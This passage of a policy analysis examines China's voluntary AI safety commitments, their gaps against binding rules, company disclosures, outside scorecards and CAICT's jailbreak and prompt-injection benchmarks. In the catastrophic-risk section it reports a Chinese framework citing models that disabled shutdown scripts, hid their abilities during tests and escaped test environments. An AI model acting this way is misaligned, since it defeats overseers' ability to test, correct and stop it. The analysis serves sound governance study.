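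The companies promised to test such an agent before release and to study whether agents contain uncontrollable elements. They didn't promise to give customers a way to stop the agent, and the ethics rules only make user control something for reviewers to consider.

After many Chinese companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in early 2026, central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. Zhang and colleagues report that China's national computer emergency response team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data. The AIIA issued guidance telling organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut down abnormal behaviour. These measures mainly targeted the organisations using the agent.

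The last case is an update to a chatbot the company has already filed. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires the company to update its algorithm filing when the filed details change, and the 2018 rules require a new assessment if the change significantly affects the service's influence on public opinion. The company must also repeat the assessment when a human-like service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins. The standard calls for a new in-house assessment after an important update.

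A small update may trigger none of these, but Commitment II still requires a test. Concordia AI reports that regulators must have access to a model before it is first deployed so they can check its performance. Neither the promise nor the standard gives them the same access before each later update, so the company may be the only one to test the version people use.

### Legal duties missing from the promises

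The Commitments omit some of the duties that Chinese regulators enforce most actively. They don't mention "socialist core values" or the list of banned political content in Article 4 of the Interim Measures. They also leave out the duties to label AI-generated content, report illegal content and illegal use to the authorities, and provide a system for public complaints. They include no promise to respect intellectual property in training data or to stop children from becoming dependent on a service.

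The duties still apply despite these omissions. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The CAC said Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data and output and improved their labelling. All four chatbots come from groups that signed the Commitments.

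The intended audience may explain part of the difference. In their preamble, the companies describe such promises as "key to earning the trust of the global community". A promise to enforce Chinese political censorship would do little to earn that trust, and the companies have to enforce it anyway.

### The gap on catastrophic risk

Neither the binding rules nor the Commitments set a threshold for catastrophic risk. A company has no specific duty to assess whether its model could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon, and to stop if the danger reaches a set level. A model can pass the standard's content tests and still have dangerous abilities. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that Chinese regulation mainly targets content and security harms.

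TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which has been published in three versions, does address these risks. Version 1.0 (2024) warned that AI could make it easier for non-experts to design and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also described AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. It proposed registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", without giving a number, but the generative AI filing system still has no such threshold.

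The companies signed the Commitments three months after that version appeared, so the risks were already in an official Chinese document. The second version followed in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the risks it covered had changed significantly, partly in response to the spread of open-source models and the arrival of reasoning models. The second version also made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

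The third version came out on 14 September 2026. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 prepared it under the CAC's guidance, with research institutes and companies. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It warns that AI may begin to improve itself faster than people can predict or control and calls for work on shared norms for catastrophic risks.

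The Framework is only guidance, but it may influence enforcement. In an interview published by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that regulators could use it as a yardstick when supervising companies.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a more detailed model for thresholds in July 2025. Their voluntary framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, covering cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. Signing the Commitments doesn't oblige a company to adopt any part of the framework.

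### Whether vague promises add anything

A sceptic might say that a company can't fail to keep the parts of the Commitments that go beyond the law, because it sets the terms itself. This criticism is fair for the baselines in particular, since a company could set one that its existing models already meet and change nothing.

The usual reply, that the promises cover stages of development the Interim Measures exempt, is weaker now than it was in 2024, because the AI Ethics Measures also apply inside companies and give their committees real powers. It is also weaker than it seems for internal models, since Commitment II may not require a company to test one before using it.

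The reply is much stronger for open-weight releases and routine updates, because Commitment II commits the company to expert testing before release. The company can choose easy tests, but if it releases a model without any testing, it breaks its promise even if the release is legal.

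## What holds companies to the promises

When a company breaks a promise without breaking the law, the CAC has no obvious reason to act. Somebody else has to notice and put pressure on the company. That pressure might come from bad publicity, a failed outside test, or the ministry behind the pledge. Regulators could also turn the promise into a rule.

### What the companies have published

In July 2025, 18 companies described 43 of their safety practices on the website that CAICT and the AIIA set up for the Commitments. The practices, which CAICT groups under the six commitments, include safety team structures, risk management plans, safety baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. Concordia AI found the entries brief and "relatively generic", with little detail about any individual company.

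Eighteen companies contributed 43 practices, an average of about 2.4 each for six commitments. The website listed 22 signatories, so at least four had apparently contributed none.

CAICT's January 2026 report gives examples from named signatories, though it doesn't link them to the 43 entries. China Mobile has internal guidance on the risks in its AI infrastructure and services. Alibaba applies a list of compliance points on personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property throughout a product's life. iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and model interfaces, and runs penetration tests to find flaws such as unauthorised access. *AI for All Safely, Securely and Trustworthy*, on the website of ZTE, a later signatory, is vaguer, mentioning risk-based control and a "security culture".

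The law already requires most of this. Alibaba's list largely restates legal duties, and China Mobile's guidance resembles the internal systems that the algorithm recommendation rules have required since 2022. iFlytek's penetration tests go slightly further, and publishing baselines and red-teaming methods also goes beyond the law. But generic summaries can't show whether a company tested a particular model before a particular release, as Commitment II promises.

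Some signatories have published more on their own. DeepSeek published a safety evaluation in *Nature*, its first, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. DeepSeek found that open-source models, including its own R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, were especially vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). It has also reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills, but Zhang and colleagues note that it did not disclose the results. They cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations.

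Huawei and Zhejiang University published results for DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a modified version of DeepSeek's model. According to TechRepublic's *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Rules*, the model blocked nearly all of 14 common threats but stopped only a little over 40% of jailbreaks. Huawei built it to comply with Chinese regulation, so the law explains this work better than the Commitments do. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25*, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and MiniMax revealed more about their approach to safety in their stock market listing documents, but companies write those documents for investors.

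In September 2026, Concordia AI reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. In October it reported a new safety department at ByteDance and measures to curb cyber offence with Kimi, Moonshot AI's model. Moonshot is not a signatory, so companies evidently have reasons besides the commitments to take such steps.

### An outside scorecard

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a broader view of three signatories. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey of the companies. The scale runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

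| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | No |

None of the three had published a safety framework. They got a little credit for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". Zhipu and Alibaba also gained slightly from having dedicated safety teams. The institute attributes all three companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own safety leadership. If that is right, the law has shaped their behaviour much more than the pledge.

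Western companies also did badly. Anthropic got the highest grade, only a C+, while the American company xAI and the French company Mistral both failed. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause development.

But the grades are a poor measure of compliance with the Commitments. Much of the index covers catastrophic risk, which the Commitments barely address, so a company could keep all six promises and still get an F for "existential safety". The institute relies mainly on public information and can't verify what companies tell it. It acknowledges that it is hard to tell a company that does little from one that discloses little, which matters for DeepSeek, whose tests are unpublished. Reviewers also chose their own weightings, and not all of them graded every area. They did receive a briefing on Chinese regulation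 so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies by Western disclosure habits.

Researchers could score companies directly on how well they keep the Commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight promises they made to the US government in 2023, using a detailed rubric they wrote and applied to each company's disclosures. A similar exercise for the Chinese signatories, based on the July 2025 disclosures, would leave many rubric items blank.

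### Outside testing

In its January 2026 report, CAICT proposes that the industry use sandboxes and work with third parties to test whether companies' disclosures are true and their measures effective. The report came more than a year after the first companies signed the commitments, and it presents this testing as future work.

CAICT already tests models with the AI Safety Benchmark, which it runs through the AIIA with more than 30 other organisations. The benchmark has over a million test items and uses more than 20 attack methods, including prompt injection (hiding hostile instructions in a model's input). It began in April 2024 with three broad subjects: legal and political red lines, data security, and social ethics. Version 2.0, from 2025, covers content, safeguards, applications, particular settings and frontier risks.

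In 2025 CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models for risks that the companies had not specifically promised to check. Nine of the models came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks.

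But the tests put little pressure on individual companies. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, notes in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) that CAICT anonymised most of its reported results. For example, an unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content at a rate that rose by 200% when testers tried to induce it. Anonymous results like this are little help to customers choosing between models.

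Ding had earlier worried that the benchmark was shrinking. The first version tested whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity, but he thought the update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). He later corrected himself, having missed the coding tests. All 15 models in CAICT's published hallucination results had rates above 10%, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

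CAICT changed its approach to publication in 2026. It invited companies to register models for tests in June and July, and said it would issue certificates and publicise the results. This could make the benchmark matter more to buyers, but companies that expect to do badly may choose not to register.

In July 2026 a research centre led by MIIT began recruiting companies and experts to help build a second benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). It will assess content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, using automated attacks and human oversight. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, as GB/T 45654-2025 does, and the centre says it should support industrial compliance. It therefore looks more like a tool for meeting the existing standard than a check on the Commitments.

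Independent testers don't need a company's permission to test a model they can access. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of 18 leading models against the red lines in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI. Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform, and in August 2026 it reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Tests like these can expose a dangerous model, but checking whether its developer ran its own tests first would require access to the company's records.

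### Pressure from the state

Singer was making a prediction when he wrote that MIIT's backing gives the Commitments weight, since the AIIA had published them only a month earlier. He cited no case in which the ministry had pressed a company to keep such a promise.

Companies still have reason to stay on good terms with CAICT, because it helps write national AI standards as well as running the benchmark. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026), CAICT's Wei Kai is a vice-chair of TC260's AI safety group, alongside officials from the national computer emergency response team and a police research institute. A company that ignored CAICT could have less say over standards its products will have to meet.

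So far, though, CAICT has treated the signatories gently. In its January 2026 report it still counted all 22 of them, although only 18 companies had disclosed any practices, so a company could apparently stay on the list without disclosing anything. CAICT also depends on the signatories' cooperation, and in the same report it thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, all signatories, for their guidance and support. This relationship makes it easier to share good practice, but it also makes it awkward for CAICT to expose a company that breaks its promises.

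When officials are worried, they have stronger tools than the pledges. In early 2026 they responded to the risks of OpenClaw by restricting its use in state bodies. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan has described a system that does not require regular red-teaming of the most advanced models. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, she said it relies mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report to the government in time. The promise to test before every release therefore depends on the companies' good faith.

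### From pledge to law

The Commitments could also gain force if binding rules build on them. Singer sees the AIIA's recommendations and self-discipline pledge of 2019 and 2020 as groundwork for the later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

However, the sequence is weak evidence that the pledge led to the regulation. Regulators and companies may have been responding separately to the same public concerns, or officials who already planned to regulate may have used the pledge to prepare the industry. Singer doesn't compare the wording of the texts or quote anyone who drafted the rules. MIIT was involved, but the CAC led the regulation, and the AIIA's influence on the CAC is harder to assume. A proper test would also count the pledges that never led to a rule. Ideas may plausibly pass from CAICT's working groups to regulators, but we can't predict from this one case which of the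 six promises, if any, will become law.

The Commitments may already have provided a second case, since reviewers under the AI Ethics Measures are to examine much of what signatories promised to study in Commitment VI. MIIT backed both texts, and CAICT dates the draft measures to August 2025, eight months after the signing. But general ethics rules already existed, and the AIIA is not alone in its concern about bias in AI, so the measures might well have looked the same without the Commitments.

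Zhang and colleagues want regulators to go much further and require frontier safety policies. Much like the frameworks promised in Seoul, these would set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and specify safeguards for each in advance. China's emergency system already divides disaster management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the policies would fill in the first two stages for AI.

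The proposal builds on the generative AI filing. Before approving a service, regulators would require a frontier safety policy and results from catastrophic risk tests, in addition to the current documents and content tests. The policy would have to cover several thresholds beyond the model's current abilities, with extra safeguards for each. Developers might have to run Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests and report the results. Regulators could let companies choose their own thresholds, as California does, or prescribe safeguards themselves. TC260 could also write the requirements into a new standard, or the legislature could put them in a future AI law.

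The case for binding rules has grown stronger since 2024. The Chinese companies that signed in Seoul have a poor record with voluntary frameworks, and Zhang and colleagues point out that Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause development in February 2026, citing collective action problems. A company that holds back alone may lose ground to its rivals, but a legal requirement applies to its rivals too.

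The paper also acknowledges several weaknesses. Safety policies work best for dangers that developers can foresee and measure. Companies that audit themselves may hide bad results, while government requirements may become rigid. Policies tied to the filing system would also miss models used only inside a company and perhaps open-weight releases. To cover these, regulators would need to make the duty apply when a company develops a powerful model, and a national law would suit that better than the filing rules.

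Such a law does not seem close. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans became vaguer, according to Concordia AI. The legal scholar Zhou Hui has called for a law that would let the State Council suspend the development or use of extremely dangerous AI, but acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive law now. Standards are easier to change, and TC260 is more likely to act first.

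AI agents will better test whether pledges become rules. On 4 November 2026, CAICT and 19 other founding organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, released a self-discipline convention on agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures. Some concern safety, such as verifying that agents can be trusted, defending them against attack and protecting users' data. Others are closer to industrial policy, including making different companies' agents work together and speeding up their use in manufacturing. The companies accept oversight by industry associations and the public, much as they accepted "the oversight of all stakeholders" in 2024. The published account mentions no penalties.

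The rules for agents are still being developed. TC260 made agent safety a priority for 2026 and has published a 90-page report on the risks of autonomous agents, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes. If TC260's eventual standards repeat specific measures from the convention, the link between pledge and rule will be easier to trace than it was for the algorithm rules. It would still be hard to say that the companies' promises caused the change, because CAICT led the convention and also helps run the TC260 group that works on AI safety.
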